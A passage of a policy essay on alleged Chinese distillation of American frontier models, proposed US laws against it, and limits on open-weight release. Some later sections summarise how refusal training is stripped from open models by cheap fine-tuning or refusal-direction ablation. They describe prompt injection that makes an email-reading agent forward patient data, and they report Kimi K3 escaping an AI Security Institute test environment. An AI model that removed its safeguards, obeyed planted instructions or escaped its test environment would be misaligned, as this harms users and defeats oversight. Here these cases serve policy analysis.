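| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
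| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named without a count |

The June figure for Alibaba probably overlaps with the September one. The figures also measure traffic, not all of which became training data. Alibaba also used Claude for its own engineering, and most of Z.AI's exchanges in one ten-day period went to cleaning up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed them its replies, so part of the traffic was ordinary use that the laboratories saved.

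On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) made a stronger claim in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said distillation is the core of the strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, "not merely a supplement". They also said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

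Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, but the company could have made those changes and also trained on Claude's outputs. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September allegations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese government rejected the accusations, said that American companies do similar things, and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used the accusations to contain Chinese AI. In private, at a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property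 theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters.

Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses and is the only party that can see the traffic. Some outside evidence supports its accusation. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), researchers asked leading models to identify the author of a single piece of writing. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised early releases from Moonshot and Alibaba fairly well, but it and two other models mistook the newest ones for Claude or GPT. The researchers infer that the newer Chinese models no longer write like their predecessors. Training on Claude's or GPT's text would produce this change, but the result reveals little about how much ability the models gained along with the style.

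### What the answers would cost

The cost of distillation is too low to deter a company. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February produced 5,000 tokens of output, the total would be 80 billion tokens, which would cost US$1.2 million at US$15 per million tokens.

Both assumptions may be too low. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 160 to 400 billion tokens in total, which would cost US$2.4–6 million at the same price. Anthropic's best public model costs more, at US$50 per million output tokens, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). At that price the original 80 billion tokens would cost US$4 million, and September's 190 million exchanges about US$48 million. These sums exclude discounts and the charge for text sent to the model. The agencies say the Chinese companies saved money by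 buying subscriptions in bulk.

Developers rarely publish what a frontier model costs to train. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than US$100 million. If costs have since grown two- to threefold a year, as CSIS estimates, a frontier model in 2026 would cost very roughly US$0.8–2.7 billion. The US$1.2 million is about a thousandth of that.

That comparison makes distillation look better than it is, because the money buys only examples. The developer must still pay to pretrain the student (the first and largest stage of training, on general text) and to improve it afterwards. The agencies object that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of US$5.6 million leaves out the data it took from American models. But even 16 million exchanges at list price would raise that figure by only about a fifth. The figure also covers only the final training run, and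 earlier experiments probably cost far more than the data.

Distillation's contribution is better judged by what its examples replace. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says that American developers pay specialist companies billions of dollars to have experts in mathematics, medicine and other fields solve problems and write down their reasoning. The essay argues that Chinese laboratories could hire such experts at home, but use models because they are much cheaper and easier to manage. On this view, distillation saves the laboratories a great deal of money and some time, but gives them nothing they could not get otherwise.

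The saving matters more to a small developer. At the same assumed length and price, 10,000 answers cost US$750. A university department can afford that, but it could not pay experts to write 10,000 answers.

### Whether distillation explains Chinese progress

The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much the data improved their models. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* also calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI, based on academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. Those papers establish that Chinese researchers distil widely and value American reasoning traces. But many of them describe small, specialised systems, such as one for social media monitoring, and are poor evidence about frontier models.

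Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they do not say so.

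The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 had any influence on K3. Anthropic's report, published two days after the advisory, also casts some doubt on the agencies' claim. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the related Mythos models, an attempt on Fable that Z.AI abandoned. Most of the Moonshot traffic it describes went to the older Opus models.

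Lambert's main objection is that distillation helps mainly in the supervised fine-tuning that follows pretraining. In that stage a student model learns from finished examples, and about a million good ones are usually enough. He considered the 150,000 exchanges first attributed to DeepSeek negligible, but thought that MiniMax's and Moonshot's data could meaningfully improve a model. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens, a quarter of the 80 billion in the example above.

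Reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning, and its rewards usually come from a program that checks the model's attempts at problems. The model has to make these attempts itself, which takes most of the compute, and another model's answers cannot replace them. As developers have expanded this stage, the share of a model's final ability that comes from copied examples has fallen. The Zyphra researcher agrees and adds that copied examples are a useful starting point but not a necessary one, because DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone. That version was less efficient and somewhat erratic.

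Some newer methods blur this division. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token, so the student learns how to continue from its own mistakes. Alibaba reported that one of its Qwen3 students scored 74.4% on a mathematics competition after this training, compared with 55.0% after training on the teacher's finished text. It also reported that on-policy distillation took about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning would have needed. The method usually requires a teacher whose probabilities the developer can read, which favours open-weight models. Lambert thinks these models are now strong enough that Claude and GPT are less necessary as teachers.

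Lambert and Zyphra have interests of their own, since both use distillation to build models and would be hurt by rules against it. Their claims about how training works are easier to check than the agencies' claim, because Chinese laboratories publish much of their method. Their estimates of distillation's overall effect are less reliable, since neither has seen those laboratories' data.

Sokhansanj argued in July that nobody knew whether distillation advances models near the frontier or mostly helps smaller ones, and proposed that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation find out before Congress passes strict laws. Two of his supporting points are now out of date. He wrote that DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, had made only 150,000 exchanges, and that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning. Anthropic has since alleged that DeepSeek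 made more than 12 million exchanges in two weeks and that several laboratories extracted hidden reasoning. His main point still holds, because the number of exchanges does not show how much distillation improved the models.

An experiment could measure how much distillation adds to a large model by training two otherwise identical ones, one with the distilled data and one without. The published experiments used much smaller models. The students in the two described above had between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, whereas Z.AI's current flagship has 750 billion. Anthropic says that distillation gave "significant uplift" in its own research with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it has not published the size of the gain or of the student. It is therefore well established that distillation improves small models, but estimates of how much it adds to large ones are informed guesses,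 including IFP's estimate that it erases about half of the American lead.

### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

American companies have recently made distillation harder, which offers a rough test of how much Chinese laboratories need it. Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.AI had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). One of Reuters' sources said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead.

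The longer delays in the Reuters story would result from the American chip rule that took effect on 19 November, not from the safeguards. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power outside China. Z.AI had still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the chip rule threatened to push it into 2027. The safeguards had therefore helped to cause a delay of a month or two at most when Reuters published the story.

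Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 that week, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and claims that it matches models three or four times as large. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few unnamed people and the safeguards are still new. But it fits Fedasiuk's expectation that losing distillation would slow Chinese laboratories without stopping them. It also counts against the agencies' description of distillation as the core of the laboratories' work, because Z.AI appears to be in less trouble than that description would suggest.

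Kyle Chan of Brookings told Voice of America that restricting distillation takes effect sooner than restricting compute (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). Distillation is used in the later stages of training, he said, so obstructing it soon affects the updates that companies release between flagship models, while a shortage of compute affects the long pretraining runs for the flagships themselves.

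Losing distillation would hurt some developers more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written from an investor's point of view, predicts a temporary setback that would be worst for independent laboratories such as Moonshot. Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi have their own sources of data and can pay for more. A university or start-up in a developing country is much smaller than Moonshot and has fewer alternatives. It is also more likely to want a small model for one language or task, and the experiments show the clearest gains from distillation for such models. Its main protection is that it can still distill from downloaded models, as long as developers keep publishing good ones.

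## Rules against distillation and the developers they would reach

No American law deals specifically with distillation. AI companies forbid it in their terms of use, and since April 2026 the White House and members of Congress have looked for ways to back those terms with government penalties.

Intellectual-property law gives the companies little help. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, distillation copies none of a model's code, copyright protects AI-generated text only when a person has contributed enough to it, and patents are a poor fit. Laws on computer fraud and trade secrets cover some of the conduct, but Maldonado (2026) argues in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that they are probably too weak to stop large state-backed campaigns.

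### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies. It concerns industrial-scale campaigns by foreign organisations, mainly in China, to extract abilities from American frontier models using coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Michael Kratsios, who signed it, promised to work with American AI companies to identify these campaigns, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026).

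A memorandum to agencies cannot make anything illegal for a private developer, but it does indicate that officials are looking for large-scale deception. A Nairobi start-up with one paid account does not fit that description. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from a think tank that favours government intervention, calls for further policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips, and for specific ways to hold distillers accountable.

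### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main proposal in Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced on 15 April. It would let the government sanction foreign developers for a "model extraction attack". This means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model, in any of these ways:

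- getting round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms of use that specifically prohibit training or improving another model on the outputs

Under the third condition, a customer who pays in its own name and hides nothing still commits an attack if the provider's terms forbid what it does with the answers. The bill sets no minimum number of queries, and the new model need not compete with the old one or come close to it. The provider therefore decides, through its contract, what counts as an attack. It can also permit distillation, since training that complies with the terms or has the owner's authorisation is exempt.

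Officials could infer a developer's purpose from the volume and pattern of its queries, their focus on particular abilities, their timing relative to the development of another model, and the coordinated use of several accounts. A company making Swahili training data would probably show several of these signs, because it would send thousands of similar prompts about one language in the months before it released a model.

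The bill protects only closed models with American owners. *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes the draft as aimed at organisations in China and Russia, but the text makes any foreign person or organisation that carries out an attack an "entity of concern", wherever it is. American developers are exempt, so if a start-up in San Francisco and one in Nairobi broke the same contract clause, only the one in Nairobi could face sanctions under the bill.

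China and Russia are the bill's original "countries of concern". The Secretary of State could add others from the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes the Democratic Republic of Congo, Myanmar, Sudan and Zimbabwe. Adding a country would change little for its developers, because carrying out an attack already makes them entities of concern. It would matter more to account sellers, because everyone in that country would become an entity of concern, and the bill also covers foreign businesses that knowingly sell accounts to such entities so that they can use a model from a place the provider blocks.

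Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to identify the attackers. It would publish their names on an AI Model Extraction Attackers List for up to five years. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add those who attacked after this first assessment to the Entity List, along with any companies they own at least half of. The President could also block any attacker's property that is in the United States or held by Americans, with exceptions for food, medicine and humanitarian aid.

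A listed Nairobi start-up would find it hard to buy American chips. Blocking would hurt it more, because American cloud companies, payment firms and AI providers could no longer deal with it. The bill sets no standard of proof for the public list and gives a developer no way to contest its listing.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, with one amendment, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In June Huizenga tried to add it to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) moves the State Department's duties under the original bill to the Commerce Department but keeps the definition of an attack, including the clause on terms of use.

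The House does not seem to have taken up that amendment. Huizenga's entry in the House Republican Cloakroom's list of amendments to the defence bill, *H.R. 8800*, concerns the AUKUS defence pact with Britain and Australia. Leaders in both chambers have since agreed to attach three chip bills to the final defence package, as Eastland reported on 4 December in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They may publish the text within days, and it could still include a distillation clause.

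If none does, the Act will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, unless both chambers pass it separately first. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The unanimous committee vote suggests that many Democrats would support the Act.

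Probably few developers would end up on a list. In its cost estimate for Congress, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects "very few additional people and entities" to be affected. It expects the extra work to require five full-time employees and US$35 million up to 2031. An operation of that size would have to concentrate on the largest cases. But the estimate covers costs to the government and to Americans, and does not count foreign developers who might stop using model outputs as a precaution.

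Maldonado supports the bill but wants Congress to narrow it. She objects that terms of use are private contracts that differ between providers, change often and forbid much harmless conduct. She would define an attack as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence for each listing, and add protections for open-source development, academic research and security testing. Of these changes, the new definition would matter most to a Nairobi start-up that pays for outputs openly, because a business could not use an exemption for academic research.

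### A definition from NIST

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides introduced on 22 October, does not define a distillation attack. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have to write a definition that allows ordinary exchange between developers of open models. NIST would then develop voluntary standards for preventing such attacks by organisations from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, or by those acting under the direction of companies based there. NIST's director could add individuals and organisations to that group.

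NIST would write the definition together with industry, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The article also lists Cuba as a fifth country. NIST would have to start working with companies within 180 days but would have no deadline for finishing the standards. The bill is before the House Science Committee and will also lapse in January unless Congress acts.

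Harrigan told Johnson that China may be choosing to stay six to twelve months behind the United States. He thinks China can copy American models for 5–10% of the cost and then overtake once American investment falters. This concern is about a large rival with a national strategy, so a definition of an attack written to address it could sensibly require large scale or state support. The definition could instead follow H.R. 8283 and include any breach of terms, which American providers would have a commercial reason to prefer.

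The standards would be voluntary and aimed at a few countries, but they could affect customers elsewhere. A provider usually cannot tell at first whether a suspicious account belongs to a Chinese laboratory or an Indonesian university, so it would have to apply the same checks to both.

### The decision not to list DeepSeek

The American government can punish a distiller without any of these bills. Officials may add a foreign organisation to the Entity List if they have reasonable cause to believe that it acts against American national security or foreign policy interests. They do not need a legal definition of distillation to do this. The organisation can be in any country, and the list already includes companies from Pakistan.

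In April the House China Committee was preparing to recommend that the Commerce Department consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to The Straits Times. In June the government reportedly decided to hold off listing DeepSeek. If officials hesitated over the best-known company accused of distillation, they are unlikely to make a small developer elsewhere a priority. But their hesitation had much to do with relations with China, and a country like Kenya has no comparable means of retaliating.

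### Voiding the terms instead

Legislators could instead make terms against distillation void. The case for doing so draws on Peter Henderson of Princeton University and Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School, who argued in 2024 that courts might well refuse to enforce many of these terms, since copyright mostly does not protect the outputs they restrict. They also thought there were good reasons not to enforce terms that discourage research and competition. At the time, no provider had tried to enforce such terms against a customer who broke them, except by suspending accounts.

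The fairness argument against these rules is that American AI companies themselves trained on other people's work. Johnson notes that media organisations and artists are suing several of them for doing so without payment or permission. The companies can reply that their research is expensive and that a distilled model may lack their safeguards.

Voiding the terms would weaken H.R. 8283 considerably, because the third way of committing an attack depends on breaching them. Account fraud and evasion of identity checks would still count, so the campaigns that Anthropic describes would remain punishable. The Nairobi start-up would be protected from lawsuits and sanctions, but a provider could still refuse to serve it, charge it more or hide the model's reasoning, and might do so more often if it could no longer rely on its contract.

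### How the rules reach developers in other countries

Most developers outside China will encounter these rules through their model provider's terms of use. OpenAI has long barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar terms. A small Swahili system that sorts patients' messages by urgency hardly competes with a frontier model, but a general Swahili chatbot competes with ChatGPT for users in Kenya, and many useful projects fall in between.

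In practice, providers tolerate distillation for training smaller, less advanced systems, according to The Straits Times. Most projects in developing countries probably fall into this category. But this tolerance gives developers no right to continue, and if a provider closes a developer's account, the developer may have to finish its dataset with a weaker teacher model.

Identity checks add another obstacle. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity with a government document before using some of its most advanced models through the API, and it accepts documents only from countries where it offers the service. A registered Kenyan company can probably pass such a check, but an informal group of volunteers or a team spread across several countries may find it harder. If a member of such a group opened an account with a relative's British passport and trained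 a model on the OpenAI model's answers, the group would meet two of the conditions for an attack under H.R. 8283, even if it had sent only a few hundred prompts.

Providers also refuse customers in some countries, including China, Russia and those under broad American sanctions. Developers there must either do without hosted teacher models or hide their location, and the bill would also count hiding it as an attack.

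OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected distillation this spring. This makes it harder for a banned laboratory to move from one provider to the next, but one company's mistaken suspicion may also spread to the others. A university whose students each open an account to build parts of one dataset would look much like a coordinated network. If all three companies blocked it, the university would lose access to most of the strongest hosted teacher models.

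Fear of liability can stop a project without any enforcement. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They barred commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited competing models. Databricks, an American software company, wanted examples that it could use commercially, so more than 5,000 of its employees wrote about 15,000. A start-up in Nairobi has no such workforce, and would have to pay native speakers to write examples, use data that someone else has cleared for commercial use, or accept the legal risk.

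H.R. 8283 is not law, so no developer outside the United States has faced sanctions under it, and all the companies that the NSA, CISA and FBI accused in September are Chinese. The evidence of a burden on developers in other countries is therefore mostly indirect. It is also hard to collect, because a project that a university's lawyers rejected leaves no public record.

### Language models built with a stronger model's answers

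Developers have often used stronger models to make up for a shortage of good text in African and Asian languages. In 2023 the Indian developer Abhinand Balachandran released Tamil-Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 adapted to Tamil. To teach it to follow instructions, he used about 145,000 examples translated from Alpaca's data and from OpenOrca, a collection of answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All of these examples originally came from OpenAI's models, but they made up a much smaller share of the whole training process, because the model had first learned Tamil from ordinary web text.

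Researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi built the dataset Bactrian-X (2023) by translating about 67,000 instructions into other languages, including Swahili, Xhosa, Bengali, Burmese and Indonesian, and having ChatGPT answer them. They used the resulting 3.4 million or so pairs of instructions and answers, in 52 languages, to fine-tune open models. Anthropic attributed about the same number of exchanges to Moonshot in February 2026. The two collections are not equally valuable, since the answers in Bactrian-X were mostly short and came from a much weaker model, but a rule that counted queries would treat them alike.

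A team at Princeton built Lugha-Llama (2025), a family of models for African languages. To find out why educational English text had helped the models, the team used GPT-4o to translate about 200 million tokens of it into Swahili. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the text's content rather than its language. A Kenyan developer can therefore get some of the same improvement from good English text, without paying for a hosted model to translate it.

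These projects could have had native speakers write the answers and translations instead of using a hosted teacher. Native speakers might have made fewer mistakes, but they would have cost far more. Open-weight teachers are now a cheaper substitute, though they work better in some languages than in others.

### Three hard cases

A Nairobi start-up might buy answers from a hosted model to make Swahili training data, a university might distil an open-weight model that was itself distilled from a closed one, and a firm might train on chat logs that other people have published. Whether these developers break any rules depends on their contracts and on H.R. 8283, because the White House memorandum and the NIST bill prohibit nothing.

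| Developer | Terms of use | H.R. 8283 |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi start-up buying answers | Forbidden if its model competes with the provider's | Covered if the terms specifically forbid the training |
| University distilling an open-weight model | Only that model's own licence applies | Not covered |
| Firm training on public chat logs | Usually not bound unless it is a customer too | Not covered unless it arranged the queries |

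The start-up is the most exposed, and its risk depends on the wording of the provider's contract. A narrow medical tool is probably safe if the terms prohibit only competing models, but if the provider changes them to prohibit training any model, building the same tool in the same way would count as an attack under H.R. 8283. Buying the answers through a data company might not help, because the bill's public list would include those who "directed" an attack as well as those who carried it out.

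The start-up can reduce the risk by asking for written permission, which would take it outside the bill's definition, though a large company can negotiate permission more easily than a small one. The start-up would also fall outside Maldonado's narrower definition because it committed no account fraud.

The university has no contract with the closed model's provider. H.R. 8283 concerns querying closed models, and the university queried only an open-weight one. It must still follow that model's licence. DeepSeek expressly allowed distillation when it released R1. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models' outputs to improve other language models. Meta allowed this from Llama 3.1 onwards, provided that the new model's name began with "Llama".

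The university could still lose access to its teacher model indirectly. If the President blocked the property of the company that made the open-weight model, an American host such as Hugging Face would have to decide whether it could keep offering the files. The emergency powers law that H.R. 8283 relies on exempts "informational materials", but it is unsettled whether model weights qualify. A cautious host might remove the files, but this would not affect any copy the university had already downloaded.

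A firm can easily find and download public chat logs without sending any queries to a closed model. WildChat contains a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who agreed to share them in return for free use, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models. A provider cannot easily claim copyright in its model's responses, though users may have rights in the prompts they wrote.

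A chat service in Jakarta that forwarded its customers' requests to a hosted model, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did, and trained on the replies would itself be querying the model. H.R. 8283 would cover it if the provider's terms prohibited the training. The bill would not apply to a different company that trained on the same conversations after users posted them online.

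## Open-weight release: the different proposals to limit it

A developer that loses access to a hosted teacher model can still distil from a downloaded one, but only as long as someone keeps publishing good open-weight models. Governments, scholars and companies have proposed several ways to limit or slow their release. Public debate often treats all these proposals as a ban on open models, although they would apply to different people and prevent different things.

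| Measure | Whom it binds | What it would stop | What it would not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing weights | Developers in the country that adopts it | New downloads of the banned kind of model | Existing copies, and models released elsewhere |
| Ban on using foreign open models | Firms, agencies or people in the country that adopts it | Use by people there who obey the law | Users in other countries |
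| Safety tests before release | Developers of models above some threshold | Release of a model that fails, if the result is binding | Smaller models, and developers beyond the law's reach |
| Export licences for weights | Developers and hosts that send weights abroad | Transfers that the government refuses | Hosted access and, so far, weights already public |
| Staged release | Usually only the developer that chooses it | Downloads for some weeks or months | Hosted access, which opens first |

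Almost nobody proposes a general ban on releasing weights, and Amodei has explicitly rejected one. Chinese legal scholars have proposed narrower bans. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes Huang Li's proposal for a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would include any model that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose weights could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The vulnerability clause would be very broad, because most strong coding models can find some software flaws.

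Bans on using foreign models are mainly an American idea. Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026 people in Washington were discussing bans on open-weight models by country of origin, or labels showing the origin. Such a ban would apply to a bank in Chicago, but not to Moonshot or a start-up in Jakarta. It would also differ from the restrictions that several governments placed on DeepSeek in early 2025. Italy's data-protection authority, for example, acted against DeepSeek's chatbot over its handling of users' personal data. That concern does not apply to downloaded weights, because a model running on the user's own machine sends no data to DeepSeek.

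The other three measures already exist in some form. The European Union requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, the United States has a voluntary testing scheme, and both the United States and China have written export rules for weights. Staged release is mostly a company practice.

### Why safeguards do not survive a download

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. The provider of a hosted model can also filter requests and replies, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave out the filters and easily undo the refusal training.

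In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used one GPU and less than US$200 to fine-tune the 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 until it almost stopped refusing harmful requests. A year later Andy Arditi and colleagues found a method that needs no retraining. They recorded a model's internal activity, as long lists of numbers, while it processed harmful requests and then harmless ones. The average difference between the two sets of recordings gave them a single direction associated with refusal. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce activity along that direction, it mostly stopped refusing and otherwise worked much as before. The method worked on 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion weights.

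These methods make a model willing to answer but cannot give it knowledge it never had, so a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material about biological threats. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of it. They could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model had a search tool.

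Filtering seems to work less well for hacking, which relies heavily on ordinary programming skill. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Filtering thus removed about a sixth of the improvement.

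### How much danger open models add

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues that policymakers should look at marginal risk, meaning the harm an open release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. Those tools include closed models, which criminals also misuse, and search engines and textbooks, which were available before open or closed models existed.

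The clearest recent misuse is in cyberattacks. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This shows that attackers use open models, but not that they would have failed without them. In November 2025 Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, a closed model, against about 30 organisations. But Anthropic could close the group's accounts and warn the targets, and DeepSeek cannot do either when attackers run a downloaded copy.

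Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it measured the marginal risk of releasing them. It assumed the worst case, in which a capable attacker fine-tunes the model for harm. It trained gpt-oss by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web access, and on hacking exercises. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" danger level in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than other open models.

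OpenAI had a stake in the result because it wanted to release the model, and the models it compared are now far out of date. Even with current models, comparing a new release with other open models can miss growth in the total danger, because each release raises the baseline for the next and every developer can truthfully report a small increase. To catch this, a regulator would have to test models against a fixed level of capability.

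Newer models are closer to such a level. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites, as American closed models had done that summer. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' hacking abilities, and later their biological abilities, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm".

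A model's large size protects against casual misuse more than against a criminal group with a budget. A senior engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that publishing China's most advanced weights changes little, because most people lack the compute to run them on a dangerous scale. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, too much to run on a laptop. But an attacker can rent a suitable server by the hour, and breaking into one hospital takes far less compute than serving a million customers.

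### Inspection, competition and defenders

Supporters of open release reply that openness also makes models safer. Nvidia and its partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July 2026, argue that security teams need AI they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

Outsiders find flaws in open models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading. If a hospital let such an agent read its email, an attacker could send a message instructing it to forward patient data. The center also found that a common jailbreaking technique got the DeepSeek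 model to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That difference matters little for a downloaded model, since its user can remove the safeguards anyway.

Any laboratory with enough chips can repeat these tests on published weights and fine-tune the model to resist. But it cannot read weights as a programmer reads code, so a flaw that no test triggers may stay hidden.

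When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with servers can sell access to the model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, according to *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York. Customers can also change host without changing model. Chinese open-weight models have gained customers this way. On 25 August, open-weight models handled 54% of the text passing through Vercel's AI Gateway, an American service that connects developers to many models, according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The figure covers only one platform on one day, but it suggests that limits on new releases would affect many paying users.

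Defenders' access is the hardest of these points to settle, but staged release can help. Ding and Anderson report that before Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and told organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. Such warnings give defenders some time to make repairs before attackers can download the model. They protect large organisations with staff to fix their software better than they protect a district hospital that installs updates once a year.

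### American rules on weights

The United States has written one export control on weights, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). The rule exempted published weights, closed models weaker than the best open one, and most fine-tuned versions of published models. The department explained that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models".

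The rule therefore did not limit open release, and a university in Indonesia could have gone on downloading open models as before. The control mattered mainly to companies such as OpenAI that wanted to install a closed model in a data centre abroad, and it would have loosened automatically as open models improved. In May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the department said it would not enforce it. The department formally repealed it in a later rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

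An attempt to stop Americans from publishing weights would probably be challenged in court. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the constitutional right to free speech protects computer source code, but courts have not settled whether it also protects weights.

The American testing scheme leaves out open-weight models. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government examine certain models during the 30 days before release, if their developers agree. On 4 August officials told the companies at a closed meeting which models the scheme would include. The exemption covers American open models, including Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama, as well as Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*, a Reuters report. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US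 tests, sources say*, however, presented it as an exemption for Chinese models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the tests are for closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that the government may review open ones later if they make a leap in capability.

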